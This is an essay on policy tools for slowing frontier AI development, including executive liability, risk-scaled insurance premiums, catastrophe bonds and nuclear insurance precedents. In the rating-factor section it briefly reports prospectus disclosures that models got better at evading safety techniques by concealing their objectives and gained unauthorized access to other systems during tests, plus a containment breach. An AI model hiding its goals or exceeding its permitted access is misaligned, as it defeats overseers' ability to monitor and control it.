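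Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the PRA acknowledged that the survey results should be interpreted with caution. *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* also notes that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates. The PRA cited one independent measure, a Banking Standards Board survey of bank employees. The share who thought their senior leaders took responsibility when things went wrong rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019, though other reforms could have contributed to the rise.

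According to Mondaq, the trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported that banks had become more cautious. As an industry body, UK Finance has an interest in showing that its members have reformed, but also in complaining about regulation.

Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, report more open-ended interviews in which some people in the industry described greater professionalism and clearer records of how firms reached decisions. Others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves. Clearer records may help a regulator find out who approved a dangerous AI release, but a manager can write a careful memo and still approve the release.

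Less evidence supports the fear that personal liability would drive people away. As the rules took effect in 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* quoted lawyers and compliance experts who said some bankers were avoiding senior posts or playing down their importance. Eight years later, most of the people whom Hickman and Brener interviewed thought the regime had had little effect on recruitment, though some said it deterred candidates for non-executive posts. They did not confirm reports that candidates wanted "danger money". This may be because the personal risk turned out to be small.

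### How often British regulators punish senior managers

British regulators have punished few people under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR). IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that by 2023 the FCA had opened 64 investigations under the rules and taken enforcement action in one. More than half were still open. The PRA opened investigations into 26 people between January 2016 and late 2020, but the cases it had concluded mostly involved breaches of older standards.

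The first enforcement action for breaking the rules specific to senior managers involved a failure that resembles a rushed AI release. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not properly checking that a supplier was ready. The law firm Linklaters expected the case to be "just the first of an imminent series".

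Further cases did not follow quickly. In January 2024 the PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808 for failures that included weak controls on large loans and poor record keeping. JD Supra describes this as only the third successful action since 2016 by either regulator against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules.

By a rough calculation, the average threat was small. The PRA counted about 7,850 senior management functions at the firms it regulated. If all three people had paid the same fine as Hunter, the expected fine would have been about £6 per function per year. This average understates the threat to managers who break the rules, because most presumably do not, and it leaves out the damage to a career. But even a manager who expected a much higher chance of punishment would have had little to fear from a fine the size of Hunter's.

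Managers may also face penalties inside their own firms. The PRA recorded nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led firms to reduce the variable pay of a responsible individual. However, the rules allowing these cuts predated the regime, and the data did not show that the regime had made them larger or more frequent. Firms must also tell regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 of these notices about senior managers, which could mean that senior managers rarely broke the rules or that firms seldom disciplined them formally.

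A ban can hurt a rich executive more than a fine. In 2023 the FCA decided to ban James Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, from senior roles in finance and fine him £1.8 million over a misleading letter Barclays had sent the regulator. A tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the fine, according to the law firm Farrer & Co. Crosby (2026), in *FCA Eyes Higher Fines After Setbacks In Staley Case*, reports that the FCA now plans to raise its fines on individuals after losing parts of several cases. The Staley case was about what the regulator had been told rather than how much risk the bank took, which again suggests that false statements are easier to punish than reckless strategy.

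Low enforcement does not prove that the regime failed, because a rule that everyone obeyed would also produce few cases. In their later article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), Hickman and Brener conclude that the lack of enforcement matters little except as a signal. But that signal could matter a lot to an executive who stands to make hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release and wants to know whether anyone is ever punished.

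Australia introduced a similar regime for bank executives, and the research on it has a similar weakness. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, surveyed and interviewed accountable executives and their staff at 15 organizations (41 interviews). They found that executives felt more accountable and that this encouraged more diligent risk management. The interviews are enough to describe how people experienced the rules, but people's accounts of their own diligence are weak evidence that losses fell.

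### The British reforms of 2025 and 2026

The British government began consulting on a lighter version of the regime in July 2025 and received 58 responses. Several respondents said the yearly certificate for staff below senior manager level had become a formality. Large firms were making thousands of individual assessments a year, and respondents saw no clear evidence that these improved accountability.

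An AI law requiring a chief executive to sign a safety certificate would be different, because it would cover one person and one decision. But if it required a certificate for every minor model update, executives might start signing them without reading them.

The regulators made the first changes in April 2026, when they simplified several of their own rules. The planned cut in advance approvals is in a bill before Parliament, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The UK government also plans to repeal the statutory duty to report breaches of the conduct rules, leaving regulators to decide what firms must report. If regulators require less reporting, researchers will find it even harder to tell whether the regime works.

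### Certified accounts and lower corporate risk-taking

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American executives certify their companies' accounts from 2002. Companies can make their profits look better by changing accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. They can also change the business itself, by cutting research or offering discounts just before the end of a quarter. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that manipulation through accounting estimates rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through changes to the business rose after the Act.

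Executives changed their behavior, but partly by switching to a method the certificates did not cover. An AI executive who had to certify public releases might similarly move risky work to models the company uses only internally. The study has no comparison group of similar companies outside the Act, so some of the change may be due to the collapse of Enron, which also made investors and auditors more suspicious of accounting tricks.

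*Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American companies reduced investment in research and equipment relative to the others, held more cash and had less volatile share prices. The fall in risk was probably accompanied by a fall in useful activity.

The Act also strengthened the role of independent directors and required new checks on internal controls, so nobody can tell how much of the decline came from personal liability. American companies may also have responded differently to the end of the technology boom. For people who want to slow frontier AI, this is encouraging evidence that a law can make whole companies more cautious, though they might not give up the most dangerous projects first.

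### Laws that reduced executives' exposure

In 2001 Nevada moved in the opposite direction, protecting directors and officers from liability for damages to the company or its shareholders unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. Much of this gap arose because companies that wanted protection for their managers chose Nevada, but they also found some evidence that the law itself made misreporting more common.

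Donelson and Yust (2014) addressed this problem by comparing changes after 2001 in companies already in Nevada with changes in similar companies elsewhere. The Nevada companies' value and operating performance declined, which suggests the threat of lawsuits had restrained managers in ways that benefited shareholders. Nevada companies tend to be small, so the result may not apply to a large AI laboratory with powerful investors.

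Research also suggests that lawsuits can discourage useful risks. Between 1989 and 2005, many American states made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2021) found that companies in those states then spent more on research and produced more patents. The states adopted the laws at different times, so a single national event is unlikely to explain the result.

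Patents measure innovation, not safety, and advocates of a slowdown may want to avoid faster innovation by frontier developers. But the finding confirms that liability also hinders some research that harms nobody.

Delaware's 2022 change, which allowed companies to excuse senior officers from some damages for carelessness, is harder to study. Companies must amend their charters to offer this protection, and those that do may already differ from those that don't. The protection is also narrow, so its effect on how officers run the business might be too small to detect.

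### Convictions of food and drug executives

The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which allows courts to convict executives who did not know about an offense, has produced so few prosecutions that the evidence consists mainly of individual cases. In one of the best known, the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleadingly marketing OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as less addictive than other opioids. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors under the doctrine, agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million and received probation. The government also excluded them from federal health programs for years.

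In 2020 the related company Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felonies, mostly for conduct after the first case. Convicting three executives had not been enough to change the company. Prosecutors had not charged the Sackler family, who owned the company and had the most to gain from its sales. This single case cannot show whether executives at other drug makers became more careful.

After a salmonella outbreak in 2010 led to the recall of about half a billion eggs, Austin DeCoster, who owned the egg producer, and his son Peter, who helped run it, each received a three-month prison sentence. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Federal egg safety rules also took effect during the summer of the outbreak, so any later improvement in egg safety could have come from those rules and the inspections that followed, rather than from producers' fear of prison.

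### Workplace deaths and industrial manslaughter laws

Industrial manslaughter laws punish companies, and in some places senior officers, when serious negligence kills a worker. The Australian Capital Territory adopted one in 2004 and Queensland in 2017, and most other parts of Australia have done so since. Australia's rate of workplace deaths roughly halved between 2007 and 2017. For almost all of that period, only the Capital Territory, with a tiny share of the country's workers, had such a law, so something else must explain most of the fall. Safer machinery and a shift away from dangerous jobs are likely causes.

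A modest effect would be very hard to detect in the statistics. If a state averages 40 workplace deaths a year, chance typically moves the annual number up or down by about 6. Clearly detecting the effect of a law that prevented 4 deaths a year would take about 19 years of figures from before the law and 19 years from after it. Frontier AI catastrophes would be much rarer than workplace deaths, so counting them could never show in time whether executive liability had worked. A regulator would need to measure something more frequent, such as skipped tests or models that escaped their test environments.

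Early Queensland cases involved small businesses. In one, a court in 2022 convicted the owner of a repair business after a load fell from a forklift and killed a man. The owner had been driving the forklift, so it was easy to connect the death to a decision by the person in charge. At a large company, several layers of managers may separate the chief executive from the dangerous act, so the same law may be much less threatening.

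### Reviews of corporate crime deterrence

Simpson and colleagues' systematic review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), and their shorter analysis, *What Works?* (2016), found that laws and punitive sanctions had small or inconsistent effects across many kinds of corporate crime. Regular inspections combined with advice to companies looked more promising, and a mixture of inspection, cooperation and punishment seemed to work best.

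The review covers companies as well as individuals, and many of the underlying studies are poorly designed. It also found few good studies of punitive sanctions, so a severe personal penalty might still work if executives thought it likely. But its finding that inspections matter fits the British experience, in which supervisors used the regime in everyday meetings much more often than anyone used it to impose a fine. An AI law that threatened executives with prison but employed no one to examine their test records would rely on the measure with the weakest evidence.

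Publicity may increase the effect of a limited number of inspections. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration policy of issuing press releases about workplaces with penalties above a certain amount. Johnson compared penalties just above and just below that amount and found that, after a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed fewer violations and had fewer injuries. One press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would. The press releases were about companies, and naming an executive could have a larger or smaller effect. There are only a few frontier developers, so each would hear about a penalty imposed on another, but it might also see the penalized rival's delay as a chance to get ahead.

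## How insurance premiums scaled to risk would work for a frontier developer

Regular inspection has a better record against corporate crime than rare, severe penalties. Insurers would have a financial reason to inspect frontier developers, because they would lose money if they misjudged the risk of accidents they had agreed to cover. Whether insurance slows developers down depends on how insurers calculate the premium.

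### From expected loss to premium

Suppose a developer's AI agents might shut down a payment network and cause $2.5 billion of harm. The chance of this in a given year is 1 percent if the developer tests carefully and 5 percent if it rushes. The developer's insurance policy has a deductible of $500 million and a limit of $2 billion, so the insurer would pay $2 billion after such an accident.

The insurer starts with its expected loss, which is $20 million a year for a careful developer and $100 million for a fast one. It then adds a loading to pay for staff, inspections and claims handling, and for a return on the capital it must hold. If the loading is half the expected loss, the premium is $30 million for the careful developer and $150 million for the fast one. With that loading, if p is the chance of an accident, h the harm, d the deductible and L the limit, the premium is 1.5p times the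 smaller of h − d and L.

An insurer would probably start from an average premium and adjust it. If a typical developer has a 2 percent chance of an accident, the base premium is $60 million. The insurer multiplies this by 0.5 for the careful developer and by 2.5 for the fast one. An insurer that could not tell them apart might charge both $90 million. The table shows each developer's premium plus its expected payments under the deductible, in millions of dollars a year.

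| | Careful | Fast | Cost of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 25 | 125 | 100 |
| Flat premium | 95 | 115 | 20 |
| Risk-scaled premium | 35 | 175 | 140 |

A flat premium doesn't slow a developer down, because the developer pays the same premium whether it moves fast or slowly. In this example, moral hazard makes a flat premium worse than no insurance. Doubling the deductible to $1 billion would raise the cost of moving fast under a flat premium from $20 million to only $40 million.

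The loading can also work like a flat premium. An insurer has to hold capital against the full $2 billion however likely a claim is. If it charged each developer $40 million for that capital instead of adding half the expected loss, the premiums would be $60 million and $140 million. The cost of speed would be $100 million, the same as without insurance.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, says cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy limit. After talking to insurers, Trout expects cover for frontier AI catastrophes to cost 6 to 10 percent, if anyone offers it. In the example, the fast developer's premium of 7.5 percent falls within that range, but the careful developer's premium of 1.5 percent is below it. If nervous insurers charged everyone 8 percent, the cover would be expensive without rewarding care.

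In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) argues that high premiums for uncertain risks would themselves be useful. Insurers charge more when they cannot judge a risk, so a developer could lower its premium by letting evaluators examine its systems. This would reward openness more directly than safety, so an open but reckless developer might pay less than a secretive but careful one.

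### What the premium could track

The multiplier has to depend on something the insurer can observe. Weil suggests the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. An insurer could also look at security, past incidents and the time allowed for testing. A developer under pressure could game any of these measures.

| Rating factor | What it might reveal | How a developer could game it |
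|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network | Test an early version, or make little effort to draw out its abilities |
| Safeguards | How well filters and monitoring prevent misuse | Tune them to the insurer's tests, or switch them off for internal use |
| Security | How hard the model is to steal | Pass an audit of written policies that staff ignore |
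| Incident record | How often something has gone wrong | Stop looking for incidents, or call them minor |
| Testing time | How much the developer is hurrying | Start the clock before the model is finished |
| Computing power | The scale of development | Split a training run among subsidiaries, or get more capability from less computing |

Test results can mislead even when the developer is honest. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a developer is unsure what its tests show, an insurer should not give it a large discount for passing them.

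Safeguards matter inside the company as well as in its products. Weil points out that the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment. An insurer that rated only the public version of a model would have missed both.

An incident record is informative only if developers report their incidents. Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). An insurer that raised the premium after every such disclosure would discourage further disclosures, so premiums, like fines, would need a discount for prompt reporting.

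A record without accidents is weak evidence that a developer is careful. In the payment network example, a careful developer has a 95 percent chance of going five years without an accident, and a fast one still has a 77 percent chance. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they would give the insurer more evidence.

Testing time is the factor most directly connected to speed. Anthropic told investors that it might delay a release for more testing and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An insurer could offset part of the cost of delay. Suppose it took $10 million off the premium for each week of testing, so that 12 weeks would cover the $120 million difference between the fast and careful premiums. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3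 billion, or about $630 million a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 5 percent, each week of delay would cost about $31 million, about three times the discount.

Computing power is harder to hide than the other factors, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But it indicates only how much a developer is doing, not how carefully. Trout accepts that insurers may have to rely on crude measures like the scale of a company's operations, but argues that premiums based on them can still restrain how much the company does.

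Premiums for ordinary technology policies do not track any of this closely. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, insurers base them on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without evaluating how a model behaves. Charging by revenue does very little to slow developers. In the two-developer example, a premium of 1 percent of the winnings would reduce the $30 billion gain from going fast to $29.7 billion.

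Insurers can make tests harder to game by choosing the tests themselves and running them without notice. But Trout warns that a liability insurer can reduce its claims either by making a client safer or by helping it hide evidence of carelessness. This is another reason to pair insurance with strict liability, under which evidence of carelessness matters less.

### Changing the price during the year

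A developer could buy a policy in January based on a careful plan, then decide in March to rush to beat a rival. If the premium were fixed until the next January, the developer would pay no more for insurance before then.

Weil proposes covering the developer's whole business for a year at a time and adjusting the premium as its activities change. Workers' compensation insurance works similarly. An employer pays a premium based on its estimated payroll, and the insurer corrects the bill at the end of the year. Weil would require a fresh assessment for some changes, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. Routine updates would stay under the existing policy.

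If the developer must wait for a new assessment before releasing a model, the insurer can slow it down without charging a high premium. This wait matters most for open weights, because the developer cannot take them back if the insurer later decides they were dangerous.

### Insurance in the two-developer race

In the race for a $100 billion prize, going fast gains a developer $30 billion and raises the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe from 1 to 5 percent. If victims can collect $500 billion from the developer, going fast adds $20 billion to its expected damages, so insurance has to add another $10 billion to the cost of going fast to make the developer slow down.

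Suppose the law requires $20 billion of cover on top of the developer's own $500 billion, and the insurer charges 1.5 times its expected loss. The premium for the whole race is $0.3 billion for a careful developer and $1.5 billion for a fast one. Insurance raises the total cost of speed to $21.2 billion, but both developers still race.

Each extra $1 billion of cover adds $60 million to the cost of speed, because the insurer charges 6 percent of the limit for the 4 percentage points of added risk. Canceling the remaining $10 billion gain would therefore take about $167 billion of cover. Without any loading, it would take $250 billion, which together with the developer's own $500 billion gives the $750 billion break-even point found earlier.

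These figures assume that the insurer can always recognize a fast developer. If it mistook a fast developer for a careful one half the time, the average difference between the premiums would halve and the cover needed would double to $333 billion. It is hard to say whether insurers could do better than that.

The $20 billion layer looks more useful if developers underestimate the danger. A founder who believes that speed adds only 0.4 percentage points to the risk expects $2 billion of extra damages instead of $20 billion, but the insurer still charges an extra $1.2 billion. The extra premium raises this founder's perceived cost of speed by 60 percent, compared with 6 percent for a founder who judges the risk correctly. Trout thinks such overconfidence is likely, because the company most willing to build a dangerous system quickly is often the one that has most underestimated the danger.

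Insurance also has more effect on small companies and routine decisions. For example, a start-up with $5 billion might have to choose between releasing a model in March and testing it until June. Waiting would cost it $500 million in profit and cut the risk of a very large accident by 2 percentage points. Without insurance, an early release adds only $100 million to its expected damages, so it releases in March. With $20 billion of compulsory cover, the early release also adds $600 million to its premium, so waiting is cheaper.

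### How much cover exists

Insurers could not come close to providing $167 billion of coverage for one developer. According to Trout, the largest individual policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Even companies that combine several policies reach only about $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital to back all their policies. Insuring both developers for $167 billion each would put about 30 percent of that capital at risk.

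Trout expects even less to be available for AI catastrophes. A few specialist insurers might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, but the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Catastrophe bonds, through which investors take on disaster risk, might add $350 million to $500 million for the whole industry at first and $3 billion to $5 billion later, according to the proposal in AI Frontiers. The next table shows how much each amount of cover would add to the cost of speed if one developer had all of it, with premiums at 1.5 times expected loss.

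| Cover | Added cost of speed |
|---|---|
| $500 million, near the limit of the present market | $30 million |
| $5 billion, a mature market in AI catastrophe bonds | $300 million |
| $20 billion, the most any company has | $1.2 billion |
| $167 billion, the amount needed | $10 billion |

Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports. Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one claim, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

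Governments could add another layer of cover. Weil mentions the American terrorism insurance program, in which the government shares extreme losses and total payouts are capped at $100 billion a year. A similar program for AI could provide $100 billion on top of the $20 billion. If the government charged developers the same risk-scaled price for this cover, moving faster would cost them $27.2 billion, still less than the $30 billion gain. If the cover were free, the cost would stay at $21.2 billion.

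An early proposal for compulsory AI insurance had limits of a similar size and would have required the most ambitious laboratories worldwide to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author gave it a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit and still considered that a good bet. The author thought a leaky ban was the most likely outcome, at 55 percent, with insurers refusing to cover risky research and companies designing their work to fall outside the definition. The author gave a 20 percent chance to developers paying for the insurance and continuing at full speed, particularly if the law let them insure themselves.

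### Refusing cover

High premiums therefore do little to slow a race for a very large prize, but insurers' refusal to provide cover could slow it a lot. If the law forbids training a frontier model without insurance, a developer that no one will insure loses any chance at the prize.

According to CSIS, nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to it, they could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. Data centers might enforce an insurance requirement for AI in the same way, by refusing to run large training jobs for uninsured developers. But a developer with its own data centers could still train there uninsured unless a regulator stepped in.

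Supporters of compulsory insurance disagree about how much it should slow development. Weil writes that if a company has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium, "that is the system working". Trout regards a complete halt caused by a shortage of insurance as a hollow victory. Unlike a premium scaled to risk, a shortage affects careful and reckless developers alike. If insurers refuse everyone, the requirement is effectively a ban, which lawmakers could pass directly if they wanted one.

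### Insurers instead of hired auditors

Weil argues for compulsory insurance partly by criticizing a rival plan. Under several recent proposals, the government would license private organizations to check that developers meet safety goals. The developers would usually choose and pay these auditors, and Weil expects them to choose lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling risky securities similarly shopped around for credit-rating agencies that would rate those securities favorably.

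An insurer, like an auditor, wants to keep its customers, but it has to pay if a developer it approved causes harm. It could hire the same experts an auditor would, and they would answer to a company with money at stake. The government would not need to judge which models are safe, but it would still have to decide how much cover to require and check that insurers could pay their claims.

This argument is weaker when the risk is rare. In the payment network example, an insurer that charged a fast developer the price for a careful one would still have a 77 percent chance of going five years without a claim. Its managers could collect bonuses and leave before the mistake became obvious. But unlike a lenient auditor, the insurer would need enough capital to satisfy its regulator, and reinsurers, which insure insurers, would have their own reasons to check its prices.

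Weil accepts that the argument fails for the most extreme risks. An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether a catastrophe costs $3 billion or $3 trillion, so the premium doesn't reflect the difference. Weil would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks beyond the policy limits. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. Developers and insurers would then pay for part of the extreme risk in smaller amounts they could afford, if the law allowed insurance to cover punitive damages.

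### Captives, mutuals and the size of the requirement

The details of an insurance law could decide whether it has any effect. Trout compares a broad, shallow version with a narrow, deep one. The first would require many companies to hold about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, but would let insurers exclude catastrophes and would accept cover from any insurer. The second would require only the few frontier developers to insure, for at least $2 billion, against named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

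Insurers could treat the first requirement as a small addition to their ordinary business, charging a rough price and waiting for claims. But waiting would be too risky with $2 billion at stake on each of a few clients, so Trout expects insurers to study how an accident might happen and work to prevent it.

Trout would also bar pure captives, which insure only their owner. A fast developer that paid its $150 million premium to its own captive would still bear the whole of any loss, and could get the premium back as a dividend if nothing went wrong. Its incentives would therefore be almost the same as with no insurance, and nobody outside the company would have examined its work.

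The largest technology companies could easily use captives. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captives are already spreading in the industry for physical risks to AI data centers. They are a reasonable way to insure a building, since the company bears most of the loss if it burns down, but they are less suitable for covering harm to strangers.

Without captives, someone else has to provide the $2 billion. Trout prefers a mutual insurer, owned by the developers and using engineers on loan from them. If five members shared losses equally, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million, so each would have a reason to object when another rushed. In the payment network example, the rival's extra 4 percent of risk would cost each other member $16 million a year, which is enough to pay for some inspectors.

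If the developers failed to set up a mutual, Trout would have the government force insurance companies to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Developers would then pay higher premiums, because outside insurers would not return any surplus to them as a mutual would. Trout intends this threat to make developers more willing to form the mutual.

A mutual has a weakness as a way to slow the race, because the competing developers own it. They might all prefer low premiums and easy inspections, especially if they believed a catastrophe was unlikely. Trout notes that under negligence, courts often judge a company by the standards of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may not want those standards to rise. Strict liability could help, as could independent directors and a regulator with access to the mutual's inspection reports.

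Even a $2 billion limit adds only $120 million to the cost of moving fast, which is small compared with what is at stake in the two-developer race. A $100 million limit adds $6 million. So Trout's proposal would have to work mainly through inspections, shared research and conditions of coverage. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover companies that do not require a second proof of identity at login.

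### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil propose in AI Frontiers that developers raise money from investors instead of insurers. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds. The entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them an annual coupon, which works like an insurance premium. After a defined AI disaster, the money would go toward the damages, and investors would lose some or all of it. If none happened before the bond ended, they would get their money back.

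The coupon would have a fixed part and a part that rose or fell with an independent index of the developer's safety practices. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a total coupon of 10 to 14 percent, five to seven times the expected loss. Investors would demand that much because the risk is new and hard to estimate. They might also worry that a disaster that triggered the loss would lower the value of their AI shares too.

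An expensive bond slows a developer more than a cheaper insurance policy of the same size, as long as the whole coupon rises with risk. If the bond is priced at six times expected loss, about $42 billion of cover would be enough to cancel the remaining $10 billion gain in the two-developer race. But Reti and Weil imagine five laboratories each paying about $10 million a year at the start for roughly $70 million to $100 million of cover. With that much cover, even at six times expected loss, going fast would add at most $24 million to a developer's costs.

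Choosing the event that triggers payment on the bonds is difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not match the harm. Paying once AI losses across the industry passed a threshold would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but would weaken each developer's reason to avoid causing those losses. Reti and Weil suggest combining approaches, for example by setting money aside after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

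One clear advantage of the bonds over a policy from a small insurer is that the money is already set aside, so payment doesn't depend on the insurer's finances. Their price would also be public. If investors refused to buy one laboratory's bonds at any plausible price, regulators and rivals would learn something about how outsiders judged its risk.

### Making rivals pay the excess

Insurance and bonds both pay only up to a limit, and Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay the rest. As shown earlier, this gives two racing developers a larger shared benefit from slowing down, but it gives neither a new reason to slow down alone. If one fails, the other pays the entire shortfall, however safe it is.

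With three or more developers, how they divide the bill matters. Friedman would base each share on a risk score, calculated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American bank regulators set deposit insurance charges in a similar way. Suppose one of three developers causes $1 trillion of harm, and its own assets and insurance cover $520 billion. The other two owe the remaining $480 billion. If their risk scores are 60 and 40, the riskier one owes $288 billion. Cutting its score to 54 would reduce its share to about $276 billion. If the first developer has a 5 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe, the lower score saves an average of $0.6 billion.

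That is a modest reward, and the inputs in Friedman's formula mostly measure size. A developer could reduce its share by training smaller models, which might slow the race, but not by testing its existing models better. Adding inspection results to the formula would reward care, but developers could game it in the same ways as an insurance premium.

Developers might also take more risk if they expected rivals to pay part of the damages. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the responsible company pay everything it can before the others owe anything. That requirement might bankrupt a company with valuable safety expertise, or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology. Friedman therefore considers having rivals start paying once the damage reaches a fixed amount instead, and treating their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay.

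The plan could be added to ordinary insurance. Friedman explains in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that commercial cover would raise the size of loss at which rivals had to start paying. Rivals could also insure one another against these bills through a mutual, with lower contributions for safer members. This would turn the remote threat of a $288 billion bill into an annual charge, which a finance department would notice more easily.

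### Insured companies and uninsured executives

Compulsory insurance can work alongside personal liability, even though it moves losses away from the people responsible, if the two apply to different things. The policy would cover what the company owes to victims. An executive would face a fine, ban or prison sentence for a personal breach, such as skipping a required test or lying to the insurer, and no policy could pay the fine. Even when the insurer paid for the damage, the company would still face its deductible and a higher premium, and the executive would still risk punishment for a breach.

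Personal liability could make the information that insurers use to set premiums more reliable. A developer applying for cover could have its chief executive certify the test results, the incident record and the time spent on testing. With $20 billion of cover in the two-developer example, a fast developer that convinced the insurer it was careful would save $1.2 billion in premiums. A founder who ran the company and owned 1 percent of it would gain $12 million from the false certification. If inspectors catch half of such lies, a sanction that the founder considered as bad as losing $24 million would be enough to deter it.

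The temptation to lie is much larger if the truth would lead the insurer to refuse cover. The lie would then protect the whole $30 billion gain from speed, including the founder's $300 million share, and to deter the founder the sanction would have to feel as bad as losing $600 million. The law against deceiving an insurer therefore needs to be stronger if the insurer can stop a release than if it can only set a price.

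Insurers often refuse to pay when a client has lied on its application, but if the client were a frontier developer, this would leave victims uncompensated. A better rule would require the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer, while the authorities pursued the executive responsible. The insurer might not recover everything, which would give it another reason to check the application carefully.

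Lawmakers would also have to decide what directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance may cover. They could bar it from paying fines for knowing breaches but let it pay for a lawyer, whose fees the executive would have to repay if convicted. Without that help, an executive who had followed the rules might settle a weak case because defending it cost too much. The same limits would need to apply to indemnities from the company.

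## What compulsory insurance did in nuclear power, oil and other hazardous industries

Several industries already have to insure against harm they cause to outsiders. Nuclear power is the most like frontier AI, because a rare accident could do more damage than the company responsible could pay for. But American reactors all follow much the same insurance rules, so it is hard to tell what effect the rules have had. The best evidence that insurance prevents accidents comes from gas stations and small oil producers, whose accidents are far more common and less severe.

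### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to help the nuclear industry grow. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the prospect of enormous claims after an accident had deterred private companies. The Act ensured some money would be available for victims and limited how much the industry would have to pay. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts for damage outside the plant.

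| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for an annual premium | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective charge | Every reactor owner, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | Every reactor owner, if the first two layers are too small | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Further relief | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

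The retrospective charge is like a premium that reactor owners pay only after an accident. Suppose an accident does $5.25 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors in the system split the other $4.75 billion, or $50 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors owes $500 million even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the charge is the same for every large reactor, so the operator that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than the others.

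The charge therefore gives operators little reason to be careful at their own plants, but some reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion after one accident. If stricter supervision of the country's weakest plant cut its chance of an accident that large from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, the company would save an average of $0.8 million a year, enough to pay for a few inspectors. Friedman's plan for frontier developers to cover one another's unpaid damages is similar, but it would charge riskier companies more and require the responsible company to pay everything it could first.

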